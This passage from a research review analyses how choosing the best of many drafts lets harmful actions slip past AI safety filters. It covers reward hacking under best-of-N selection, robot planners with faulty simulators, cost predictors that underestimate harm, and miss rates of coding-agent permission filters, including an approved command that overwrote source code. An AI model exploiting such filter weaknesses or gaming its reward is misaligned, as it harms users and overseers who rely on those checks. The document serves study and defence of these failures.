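For example, suppose an agent has 1,000 drafts to choose from, and only 0.01% of drafts are harmless and score above some high value, while 0.3% are harmful, pass the filter and score above it. On average, 0.1 harmless drafts and three harmful ones that pass beat that score, so the first bound puts the chance of a harmful choice at 86% or more. Contamination could still be well under 1%, since most drafts may be harmless and pass with ordinary scores. If instead 0.5% of drafts are harmless and above the score and only 0.002% are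 harmful and above it, the second bound puts the risk below 3%.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 candidate drafts, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. A fault confined to that 1% can dominate the choice while barely changing an average over all drafts.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that the chance of a harmful choice can approach 100% as N grows without limit. This happens if there is a score threshold, rising with N, above which the expected number of harmless passing drafts shrinks to zero while the expected number of harmful ones grows without limit. The condition can be met even without heavy-tailed errors. For example, it holds if the reward model's errors are normally distributed and more spread out for harmful passing drafts than for harmless ones, and the true rewards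 stay within a fixed range. When N is large, harmful drafts can therefore still be chosen even if they are less useful, and look less useful, on average.

### The worst case

The simplest way to see how bad this can get is to suppose that a harmful passing draft always outscores every harmless one. Let e be the probability that a single draft is harmful and passes, which is the harmful share times the miss rate, hm. The agent then makes a harmful choice whenever at least one such draft turns up. One draft avoids being harmful and passing with probability 1 − e, and N independent drafts all avoid it with probability (1 − e)^N. The residual risk is therefore

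1 − (1 − e)^N.

| Chance that one draft is harmful and passes (e) | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The middle row matches the earlier case in which 5% of drafts are harmful, the predictor misses 2% of those, and contamination is 0.12%. With 100 drafts, the worst case is about 80 times as dangerous as a random pick.

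Wachi and colleagues obtain the same formula from an example with two possible outputs. One is harmless and common, and the other is harmful, passes the filter and occurs with probability e. The reward model scores the harmful output slightly higher, though their true rewards are equal. The margin can be arbitrarily small because only the order of the scores matters. Both models have low average error. With e at 0.1% and a safety threshold of 0.95, the safety model's root-mean-square error is 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

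The formula also gives a ceiling on the chance of a harmful action under any other rule for choosing among independent drafts, because the agent can't take a harmful draft unless at least one has passed. This includes the lowest-harm rule and even a rule that picks the most harmful passing draft. When e is small, the ceiling is close to N × e until that product nears 1, so a developer who wants a ceiling of 1% with 100 drafts needs e to be about one in 10,000. Iyengar uses a similar product for answers checked by a fallible verifier, and concludes that with few attempts the system behaves almost as if the verifier were perfect.

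The ceiling holds even if e varies between situations, as long as drafts within each situation are independent. The average risk across situations is no higher than the formula gives for the average e, because risk rises more slowly as e gets larger. In practice the true risk may be much lower, since false acceptances tend to cluster.

### A toy problem

Wachi and colleagues simulated a simple case to see how quickly the risk can grow when harmful drafts don't always score highest. Each draft has a 39% chance of being harmless and passing the filter, a 1% chance of being harmful and passing, and a 60% chance of failing. Contamination is therefore 2.5%. The true reward is 0.8 for harmless passing drafts and 0.2 for harmful ones. The learned reward equals the true reward plus a normal error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for harmless drafts and 1.0 for harmful ones.

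With one draft, 2.3% of the actions taken in the simulation were harmful, reflecting contamination plus sampling noise. With 8,192 drafts, 99.96% were harmful, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. Most of the rise in harm happens between 10 drafts and a few thousand. Under the same assumptions, the risk is about 2% with 10 drafts, 14% with 100 and 69% with 1,000. When the agent chose at random among passing drafts, the harm rate stayed near 2.5% regardless of the number of drafts.

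A typical harmful draft in this simulation scores far below a typical harmless one. With 1,000 drafts, however, about 390 harmless ones pass, and the best of them scores about 1.4. About ten harmful drafts also pass. Their scores vary so much that each has a 12% chance of beating 1.4, so at least one usually does.

The result depends on that difference in spread. When Wachi and colleagues gave harmful drafts the same standard deviation as harmless ones, 0.2, choosing by task score reduced the rate of harmful choices to zero by N = 32. When they gave harmful drafts a standard deviation of 0.6, the rate was 70% at N = 8,192. The simulation shows that amplification can be extreme, but Wachi and colleagues chose the fivefold difference in spread, and the simulation doesn't show how often real scores differ that much.

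### A test with language models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from three collections that test whether language models will comply with harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 256 responses to each prompt. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored the responses, and those with a safety score of at least 0.95 passed. A reward model called Beaver then ranked the responses that passed. The researchers counted a response as truly harmful if a separate classifier, from the HarmBench project, classified it as carrying out a harmful request.

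When at least one response passed the filter, the returned response was harmful 9.1% of the time with one response per prompt and 13.4% of the time with 256. Replacing the Beaver reward model with another, Skywork, reversed the direction of the effect, even though the responses, filter decisions and harm labels stayed the same. With Skywork, the rate for 256 responses was 6.8%, lower than for one.

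A harmful response can be selected either because every response that passes is harmful, in which case no ranking could help, or because harmless responses also pass but a harmful one has the highest score. Wachi and colleagues measured the two cases separately.

| Why the chosen response was harmful | N = 1 | N = 256, Beaver | N = 256, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only harmful responses passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
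| A harmful response outscored the harmless ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total (parts may not add up because of rounding) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With a single response, the reward model has nothing to choose between, so all the harm comes from the first cause. Extra responses make that cause rarer, because they are more likely to include a harmless one. They also make it more likely that the set contains both harmful and harmless responses, in which case the reward model's scores determine which kind is chosen. Beaver gave its very highest scores to harmful responses more often than to harmless ones, whereas Skywork did the reverse.

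The way the two models were trained probably explains much of this. Beaver is the helpfulness model from a project that trained separate models to score helpfulness and harm. A detailed answer to a dangerous question may well be "helpful" in that sense. Skywork scores which responses people prefer overall, and people presumably prefer some responses because they are harmless. Propose-and-filter agents also deliberately keep the task score separate from predicted harm, so their task scores may behave more like Beaver's.

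The increase with Beaver also appeared with a different filter, Google's ShieldGemma, but it was smaller, with the rate rising from 12.1% to 14.8% (standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points). According to the published figures, with 256 responses, at least one harmful response passed for about 40% of the prompts that weren't abstentions, so a ranking that always favoured harmful responses would have reached that rate. When both harmful and harmless responses passed, a harmful one ranked first 35% of the time.

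Those rates leave out abstentions, which became rarer as N grew. ShieldGemma rejected every response for 14% of prompts with one response each, and for 1% with 256. If an abstention counts as harmless, the share of all prompts that ended in a harmful response rose from about 10% to about 15%. Part of that increase comes from fewer abstentions rather than the ranking.

The effect would probably be smaller for ordinary tasks. Every prompt here tried to elicit something harmful, so full compliance was both helpful and harmful, and a refusal was neither. In most agent work, the task is legitimate and harm is a side effect. Contamination of 9% is also far higher than one would expect, or accept, in a filter for everyday actions.

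The harm labels are uncertain too, because the HarmBench classifier makes mistakes and selection could concentrate those as well. For example, if Beaver gives higher scores to long, specific responses and the classifier wrongly flags more of these, some of the measured increase isn't real. The classifier could equally miss harm in polished responses, which would hide part of the increase. However, a language model that graded the responses for both safety and usefulness gave them lower grades as N grew under Beaver, even though Beaver's own scores kept rising. This makes it less likely that the increase is only an artefact of one classifier.

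The experiment also involves text rather than actions, though *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) tested the same selection rule on robot movements and found that as N grew, the rule picked more unsafe actions that the filter had missed. Finally, the theorems assume that the system draws its candidates independently and filters each one once, which isn't true of agents that revise their plans after a rejection.

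### Choosing by one imperfect score

Researchers had for several years studied a simpler version of the problem, in which there is no filter and the system takes the output with the highest learned reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reported the first careful measurements. Because human ratings are expensive, the experiment used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. Smaller "proxy" reward models were trained on its ratings and then used to pick the best of n outputs. As n grew, the large model's score for the chosen output rose at first and later fell.

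The results fitted a simple formula. Let d be a measure of how far selection moves the outputs away from what the language model normally writes, with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. The true score is then

d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and declines after that. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Since d grows very slowly, from 1.9 at n = 100 to 3.2 at n = 60,000, the decline can take a great many candidates to appear. Larger proxies and more training data made it milder. The paper attributes the decline mainly to extremal errors, where selection finds outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data.

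Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) later explained, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, why a good average score doesn't prevent this. They show that the chosen output falls short of a good alternative by at most the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because more candidates make it likelier that a good one is among them. The second grows in proportion to ε√N, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error over ordinary outputs. If the whole error falls on one output in N, the error there can be as large as ε√N while the root-mean-square error stays at ε, and a search through N outputs has a good chance of finding that output. They also construct cases in which the shortfall grows at this rate. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives further conditions under which selecting too hard on an imperfect reward is bound to reduce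 the true one.

More data on human preferences allows harder selection, but only up to a point. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the strength of optimization or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons in the training data, whichever is smaller. For best-of-N, the strength of optimization is roughly the logarithm of N, so the number of candidates worth drawing grows at most about in proportion to the number of comparisons.

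In this earlier work, the danger is that the reward model scores quality incorrectly. A filter adds a danger that remains even if the task score is perfect. If the draft that disables the fraud checks really is the fastest and most complete way to close the hole, an accurate task score ranks it first, so improving the score could make the outcome worse.

### When the most useful action is likely to be harmful

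Whether the highest task scores go to harmful or harmless actions depends on the task and on what the score measures. If the harmful and harmless actions that pass have the same distribution of scores, taking the highest-scoring action is as likely to select a harmful one as picking at random. Residual risk then equals contamination at every N, so amplification requires some connection between harm and score.

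One reason to expect such a connection is that precautions can make a task slower or harder. In the payment example, testing a patch on a copy of the service takes time, and keeping the fraud checks running makes the repair harder. A draft that skips these steps scores higher on speed. Safety rules are needed mostly where breaking them would help with the task, so it would be surprising if there were no such cases. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a much stronger argument of this kind. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed and imperfect goal in a complex environment provably causes a catastrophe, whereas simple or random behaviour is safe. In their account, the danger comes from extraordinary competence, and limiting capabilities by the right amount gives outcomes that are both safe and valuable.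 Their conditions concern an agent without a filter, and it is unclear how closely everyday tasks meet them. But searching for the highest task score does move an agent away from random behaviour, and a larger N moves it further.

On the other hand, many harms are also failures at the task. A patch that takes the payment service down hurts customers and leaves the company without a working repair. A draft that overlooks one problem also probably overlooks others. In such cases a high task score is evidence of safety that the harm predictor may have missed, and choosing by that score should reduce the risk, as it did with Skywork.

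The second argument seems stronger for harms that show up within the task, and the first seems stronger for harms that fall on other people or appear later. This matters for a bounded actor. If its task score also covers only a short period, a repair that corrupts the backups next month loses no points for the damage, and it gains some if it was quicker. The harm predictor is supposed to catch that kind of damage, but when it doesn't, the task score won't discourage the agent from choosing the repair.

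Harmful actions can also win because their scores vary more, even when they are usually less useful. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied this for right and wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems. If both kinds of answer have normally distributed scores, with right answers higher on average but wrong ones more spread out, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

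N = exp(D² / 2S²),

where D is the difference between the average scores and S is the difference between the standard deviations. Suppose right answers score one unit higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about seven candidates. If it is 1.2, the crossover comes at about 270,000. The formula ignores how common each kind of answer is, so for rare false acceptances the crossover would come later. Even so, a modest difference in spread can separate a rule that fails almost immediately from one that works at any N an agent is likely to use.

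Yano and colleagues used several leading reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This pattern eventually leads to decline, although the larger spread alone doesn't show at what N it begins.

Declines seem to be uncommon at the values of N that people typically use. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. Responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. For three of the reward models, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 8 to 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. This exception is worrying because an agent's actions are often code or commands.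 However, these results concern correctness, which doesn't determine whether a program is harmful.

A developer could look for the problem by labelling a large set of passing drafts and comparing the highest task scores of the harmful and harmless ones, but a good filter leaves few harmful drafts to examine. If one draft in 1,000 is harmful and passes, a set of 10,000 contains about ten, too few to show how often such drafts reach extreme scores. Gui and colleagues also prove that no finite set of candidates can guarantee good behaviour at an N larger than the set, because a rare kind of draft may not have appeared yet. The favourable result with Skywork therefore covers only up to 256 responses, and the trend could reverse beyond that.

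## Does the effect appear when the filter forecasts the results of real actions?

The effect does appear, but so far it has mostly reduced the safety benefit of considering more actions rather than added danger. In the most direct experiment, which used simulated robot arms, proposing 75 candidate actions instead of one cut safety violations by more than half when the filter's forecasts were accurate, but only slightly when they were faulty. In some tasks extra candidates made the robot more dangerous, but the researchers picked those examples because they showed the effect.

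The language-model experiments described earlier rated finished text, which contains whatever makes it harmful. The harm from an action usually depends on what happens afterwards, and the action itself may show no sign of it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, describes a case in which a user asked for a compiled program to be run to deploy a project to a staging directory, where software is kept before release. The automatic approval mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed the command, but the program also overwrote the project's source code. The damage could not be seen in the short command, but a trial run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, exposed it. A filter that forecasts consequences could catch such cases, but it can be wrong about the current situation or about what the action will cause, and it can miss harm that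 occurs after the period it forecasts.

### Robot arms and faulty simulators

In the study of robot movements mentioned earlier, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into short sequences of arm movements. Their tasks come from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves objects while gripping them in permitted ways and keeping clear of obstacles and human hands. The 60 cases cover four groups of five instructions, each at three levels of difficulty. They ran each case ten times per setting.

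At each decision, the model proposes N action sequences, where N is 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75. A simulator predicts what each sequence would do over the next five control steps, and the system scores the prediction for safety violations and for progress on the task. It adds the two scores with equal weight, carries out the sequence with the highest total, and repeats the process. An attempt lasts up to 200 steps, or 40 decisions.

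The researchers introduced errors into the predictions but not into the world where the robot acts. In one version, they added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects. In two others, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| Predictions used to choose the action | Attempts with a violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
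| None (N = 1) | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| Accurate, N = 75 | 4.5% | 49.8% |
| Noisy object positions, N = 75 | 9.8% | 44.5% |
| Arm too weak, N = 75 | 7.8% | 48.7% |
| Arm too strong, N = 75 | 9.5% | 47.8% |
| All three faulty versions, N = 75 | 9.1% | 47.0% |

Violations fell by 1.2 percentage points with faulty predictions and 5.8 points with accurate ones, so the errors removed about four-fifths of the benefit. The 1.2-point drop could be due to chance, given 600 attempts at N = 1 and 1,800 at N = 75. Some violations remained even with accurate predictions, which cover only five steps. The equal weighting also allows enough task progress to outweigh a violation that the simulator correctly predicts.

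The optimizer's curse is clearest in the scores. With noisy object positions and 75 candidates, the chosen actions had an average predicted score of 0.190, but the same actions averaged 0.020 in an accurate simulator. The gaps for the weak and strong arms were only 0.006 and 0.005. Scores vary much more when object positions are noisy, so the raw gaps aren't comparable. Dividing each gap by the typical spread of scores within one set of candidates gives about 1.5 for noisy positions and about 0.25 for each of the other errors. This fits the earlier point that shared errors weaken the curse. A simulated arm that is too strong probably causes similar errors in the scores of all 75 sequences, whereas random noise can make one sequence look much better than the rest.

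### The cases that became worse

When the simulated arm was too strong, violations in the hardest tasks near people rose from 10% at N = 30 to 18% at N = 75, and safe completions fell from 82% to 70%. When the simulated arm was too weak, violations in a banana-placing task rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50, although the robot completed the task every time.

Khattar and colleagues state that they chose these examples after seeing the results. The samples are also small. Violations rose from five to nine in 50 attempts in one example, and from four to eight in ten attempts in another. With so many combinations of task, error and N, chance alone would produce some rises of this size. When the researchers repeated the first comparison with 18 runs per case, violations still rose, from 13% to 20%, but a similar rise in a group of obstacle-avoidance tasks became weaker. The examples suggest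 that extra candidates can make physical actions more dangerous, but they don't show how often this happens. Softer selection and reweighted scores helped in some settings.

### Dangers that the filter missed

The system in this study can choose an unsafe action even when the simulator predicts the violation, because a high task score can outweigh the predicted violation. Khattar and colleagues also analysed what they call *safety-first selection* to isolate the violations that the simulator misses. This method removes every candidate with a predicted violation and chooses the remaining candidate with the highest task score. An agent that uses it is a propose-and-filter agent of the kind that Wachi and colleagues studied.

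They applied this rule to saved decisions from the 40 easier cases, recorded with noisy object positions and 75 candidates each. By using only the first N candidates, they could change N while keeping the situations the same. The rule chose an unsafe action that had passed the filter in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. The 400 attempts contained at most 16,000 decisions, so 161 is roughly 1% of them.

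Khattar and colleagues conclude that a larger set of candidates more often contains an unsafe action that looks safe and scores well. However, part of the rise in missed violations may have a different cause. At N = 5, no candidate passed in 268 decisions, which the count excludes. The number of such decisions falls to 68 at N = 10, three at N = 30 and zero at N = 50. By N = 75, the rule was therefore choosing an action in 268 situations where it had chosen none at N = 5. These situations were probably more dangerous than most, since the simulator had predicted a violation for all of the first five candidates. If about a quarter of them ended in a missed violation, that would explain the whole rise of 66, and choosing at random among the passing actions could have produced a similar increase. Counting only the decisions where a candidate passed at N = 5 would separate the two explanations.

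Fewer abstentions still matter for safety if doing nothing is safe, but the researchers didn't test whether it is. A robot arm that stops beside someone's hand, for example, may still endanger that person.

The other two errors provide a partial check, because for them the researchers counted missed violations under the original rule, which always chooses an action. As N grew, the count rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. Safety-first selection would have chosen the same actions, since a candidate with no predicted violations and the highest total also has the highest task score among those that pass.

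These counts involve no abstentions, but a similar shift could explain part of the rise. With few candidates, the simulator may predict a violation for every one, so the system takes an action that was flagged as unsafe. With more candidates, the system is more likely to find one that looks safe, and some of those are misses. This would also explain how misses could increase while total violations fell slightly. The unsafe actions that remain at high N are increasingly ones that the simulator rated as safe, so no selection rule based on the same predictions can remove them.

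### Planning with a learned score

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which a robot's forecasts are exact but its scores are not. At each step, their planner simulates 256 action sequences and scores them with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of video clips. It then acts on an average of the sequences, weighted towards those with the highest scores. Most experiments kept the number of sequences fixed and varied the strength of this weighting.

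In a drawer-opening task, a reward model trained on 300 pairs ranked 97% of held-out pairs correctly. Yet under strong selection the robot failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs, while the planner's starting policy opened it in all ten runs. The problem seems to lie in 55 pairs that the human judge had found too similar to rank, because a planner comparing 256 similar sequences has to make the same fine distinctions. A harm filter may also have difficulty distinguishing among the actions it passes, since they all have low harm ratings.

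A separate test did vary N, by taking the highest-scoring of N noisy copies of the policy's action. With a reward model trained on 500 pairs, the highest-scoring of 16 copies did worse than a single noisy copy in both tasks tested. With 2,000 pairs, selection beat a single copy at every N. In a window-opening task, stronger selection by the original planner helped regardless of how much training data the reward model had. These tests measured task performance, not harm, so the results support the general mechanism but don't indicate how dangerous a filtered agent would be.

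Ordinary accuracy tests can mislead. The drawer model trained on 500 pairs ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with true performance. A robot also makes many decisions in a row, so it has many chances to reach a situation where the scores are badly wrong.

### Predictors that learn to underestimate harm

In the robot studies, selection exploits errors that the predictor already has, but in safe reinforcement learning it can also create errors during training. An agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping its total *cost*, a measure of harm, below a limit. Many algorithms also train a predictor of future cost, whose estimate for one action includes the estimated cost of what the agent does next. When the agent is over its limit, it looks for the next action with the lowest estimated cost.

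Suppose two possible next actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. If the errors are independent, the lower of the two estimates averages 9, so the predictor learns a cost for the earlier action that is 1 too low. One step further back, the algorithm again picks the lowest estimate, this time from estimates that are already too low.

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) compared one algorithm's cost estimates with the average cost over 100 test runs. They found that the algorithm severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the cost limit. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for two more algorithms, using 1,000 runs, and found that both consistently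 underestimated cost. They argue that underestimation makes high-reward actions that break the limit look safe, so the agent chooses them.

This kind of error is especially harmful when an agent must keep its cost below a limit. Wu and colleagues point out that reward estimates can be far from the truth and still guide an agent well if they rank actions correctly, but the agent compares its cost estimate with a fixed limit, so the size of the error matters too. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same point about agents that learn from recorded data.

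None of these studies varied the number of candidates, and their algorithms mostly adjust behaviour gradually instead of choosing from a list. Some related designs are closer to a propose-and-filter agent. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020), the agent draws a new action whenever the estimated chance of failure is too high, so it takes the first action that passes. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a robot that samples 100 or 200 candidates, depending on the task, and takes the passing one closest to its intended action. If the intended action is unsafe, this rule favours similar candidates that only just pass, so a small underestimate of harm may be enough for the robot to take a harmful action.

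A predictor can also underestimate the harm of every candidate at once. Recordings of ordinary driving almost always end safely, so models trained on them get few examples of crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested models that generate video of what will happen if a car follows a given path. Starting from half a second before each of 100 real collisions, two existing models generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of cases. A model also trained on accident videos generated one in 86% of cases, and it generated a false collision in 8% of harmless clips from the same collection.

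The study then used the forecasts to choose between braking and driving on, in recordings of a van approaching a pedestrian dummy. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the study chose braking only 30% of the time with one of the older models and 100% of the time with the retrained model. The number of candidates, N, was always two, so this is evidence about errors in the forecasts rather than about the effect of N.

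### Filters on software agents

Filters that forecast consequences have had mixed results in software agents. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* tested the binding filter described earlier, which makes the agent revise a blocked action, with four language models. In digital office tasks, the filter improved compliance with safety rules for all four. In simulated household tasks, it raised the rate of confirmed safe success for only one. Predictors with good overall accuracy often missed risky actions, and several missed more of them when forecasting further ahead.

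The researchers also reversed one predictor's forecasts. Its safety score rose from 85 to 90 out of 100, but task completion fell from 82 to 14. A high safety score can therefore come from blocking useful work rather than predicting harm. The study didn't vary the number of attempts.

The filters now widely used on coding agents mostly judge a proposed action against the user's request instead of simulating its result. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) report miss rates for Claude Code's filter. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports them for the filter in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code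 from outside.

| Filter | Actions in the test | Share missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
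| Codex | Synthetic attacks using planted instructions | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Claude Code, Codex, Qwen Code | Actions outside the permitted scope | 54%, 93%, 80% | Yang and colleagues |
| The same three, with the scope stated | The same actions | 8%, 20–26%, 20% | Yang and colleagues |

The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The miss rate varies more with the choice of test. In the outside test, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools, such as a rule that the user may delete only their own files. Without those rules, the filters did little to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. About 42% of the actions that Codex proposed were out of scope, and so were 43% of those that its filter approved. Stating the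 rules greatly reduced the miss rates, and when the agents repeated the tasks with the rules included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

A filter with these miss rates may still be better than human approval. The testers who saw the planted dangerous commands rejected only 13.6% of them, while Claude Code's filter blocked 89%.

None of these tests varied N. Each figure is the chance that the filter misses a single harmful proposal, which is only one component of residual risk. Both products let the agent try another approach after a rejection, and Claude Code stops the automatic process after three rejections in a row or 20 in a session. If an agent proposed only harmful actions and the filter missed 17% of them independently, at least one of its first three attempts would pass 43% of the time. The real risk is probably much lower, because a filter that catches one harmful action tends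 to catch similar ones, and agents often switch to a different approach. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of rejections.

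## Does a well-calibrated harm predictor escape the problem?

A well-calibrated harm predictor escapes the problem if the candidates are independent and the agent chooses by predicted harm alone. The chosen action is then, on average, as dangerous as predicted, however many candidates the actor proposes. This guarantee fails if the agent also uses the task score, because a 1% rating can be right on average across all passing actions and still be far too low for the most useful ones. Stronger kinds of calibration prevent this error, but they can require a great deal of data, and they hold only while the actor's proposals resemble that data.

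### Why calibration can be enough

Let p(i) again be the predicted harm of candidate i, and let Y(i) be 1 if the candidate would cause harm and 0 if not. Calibration then means that the average of Y among the actor's proposals with a given rating equals that rating. Write E[Y | A] for the average of Y given information A. If the agent chooses candidate i using only the ratings, and perhaps a random draw to break ties, then

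E[Y(i) | all ratings, i chosen] = E[Y(i) | all ratings] = E[Y(i) | p(i)] = p(i).

The first step holds because the ratings and the random draw determine the choice, so once the ratings are known, learning that candidate i was chosen adds no information about its harm. The second holds because the candidates are independent, so the other ratings carry no information about candidate i. The third is the definition of calibration. None of the steps depends on N, so if every action that passes the filter has a rating below 1% and the fallback is harmless, the residual risk is below 1% for any N.

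In the earlier example, the lowest-rated of 100 drafts was more dangerous than its rating indicated because the ratings were unbiased but not calibrated. A calibrated predictor would have rated that draft at about −1.77 instead of −3.55. More generally, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that people who decide using calibrated predictions alone can do no better than to treat the predictions as correct.

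Calibration makes a predictor's ratings match how often harm occurs, but it doesn't make the predictor useful. As *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out, a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall average is calibrated. If 1% of all drafts are harmful, a predictor that rates every draft at 1% is calibrated, but a filter that uses it with a 2% threshold lets every draft through.

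A predictor that is calibrated on single drafts can still underestimate the harm of the chosen draft if the drafts' true harm levels are not independent. Suppose the danger comes entirely from the situation, so all 100 drafts for a task have the same true harm level. That level varies between tasks with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor's errors on the drafts are independent, also with a standard deviation of 1. Halving each raw rating makes it right on average for any single draft, but the lowest of the 100 halved ratings averages −1.25, while the true level of the chosen draft averages 0. Smith and Winkler showed that correlated errors weaken the curse, but in this example only the true harm level is shared, and the errors are independent. The 100 ratings together would reveal that level almost exactly, so the predictor should rate the drafts jointly. A commenter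 on Luke Muehlhauser's online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* similarly noted that separate Bayesian estimates leave out information that the options have in common.

### Shrinkage and the dispute over priors

Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy calibrates raw estimates by taking a weighted average of each estimate and its prior expectation:

revised estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean, where α = 1 / (1 + σ²(error) / σ²(true)).

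Here σ(error) is the standard deviation of the errors and σ(true) is the standard deviation of the options' true values. The formula pulls noisier estimates further towards the prior. The blog post *The best cause will disappoint you* (titotal, 2026) gives an example with 30 charities. Their true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50, so α is 0.8 and an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. In 10,000 simulations, the raw estimate for the top charity was typically about 50 lives too high, whereas the revised estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

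*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same kind of factor for AI systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one with the best measured score. The factor is the fraction of the winning change's measured advantage over the average candidate that is real.

If the errors all have the same spread and the options share a prior, shrinkage makes the agent less optimistic about its choice without changing the ranking. When some options are harder to judge than others, shrinkage can change the choice. In the earlier model with unfamiliar drafts, whose errors had a standard deviation of 3, α is 0.5 for familiar drafts and 0.1 for unfamiliar ones. A familiar draft rated −2 becomes −1 and an unfamiliar one rated −6 becomes −0.6, so the agent now prefers the familiar draft. This stops extra drafts from being harmful in that model, as long as the predictor can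 identify which drafts are unfamiliar.

People disagree about whether anyone can find a sound prior. Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that the solution may be excellent for people with plenty of past data on both their estimates and the results, but that most charitable decisions lack such data. Some people fill the gap by treating all possibilities as equally likely or by relying on intuition, but the analyst objects that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

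Nobody observes true values and errors separately. In the model with 100 drafts, raw ratings have a variance of 2, with 1 from true differences and 1 from error. If the split were 0.5 and 1.5, the ratings would look exactly the same, but the correct α would be 0.25 instead of 0.5. Suppose a typical draft has a 1% chance of harm. A developer who wrongly assumed an even split would estimate the lowest-rated draft's risk at about 0.17%, when its true risk was about 0.41%. The developer would need data on outcomes to discover the mistake, because more ratings wouldn't reveal it.

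For harm predictors, both sides seem right about different cases. If an agent has installed thousands of routine patches, developers can use the record of ratings and outcomes to estimate the shrinkage or check calibration directly. For harms that have happened rarely or never, they still have to rely on judgement, both to choose the prior and to decide whether the predictor is calibrated.

### When the agent also uses the task score

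Even a perfectly calibrated predictor can fail when the agent picks the most useful passing action. In the payment example, suppose the threshold is 2% and the predictor rates every passing draft at 1%. Of these drafts, 95% include a trial run on a copy of the service and carry a true risk of 0.5%. The other 5% skip the trial run and carry a true risk of 10.5%. The predictor doesn't distinguish the two groups, but its rating is calibrated because the average risk is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10.5% = 1%.

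Skipping the trial run saves time, so suppose that untested drafts always get the higher task scores. The agent then picks an untested draft whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95^N if N drafts pass. The risk of the chosen action is

0.5% + 10% × (1 − 0.95^N).

| Passing drafts (N) | Rating of the chosen draft | True risk, random choice | True risk, highest task score |
|---|---|---|---|
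| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 1% | 1% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 1% | 1% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 10.4% |

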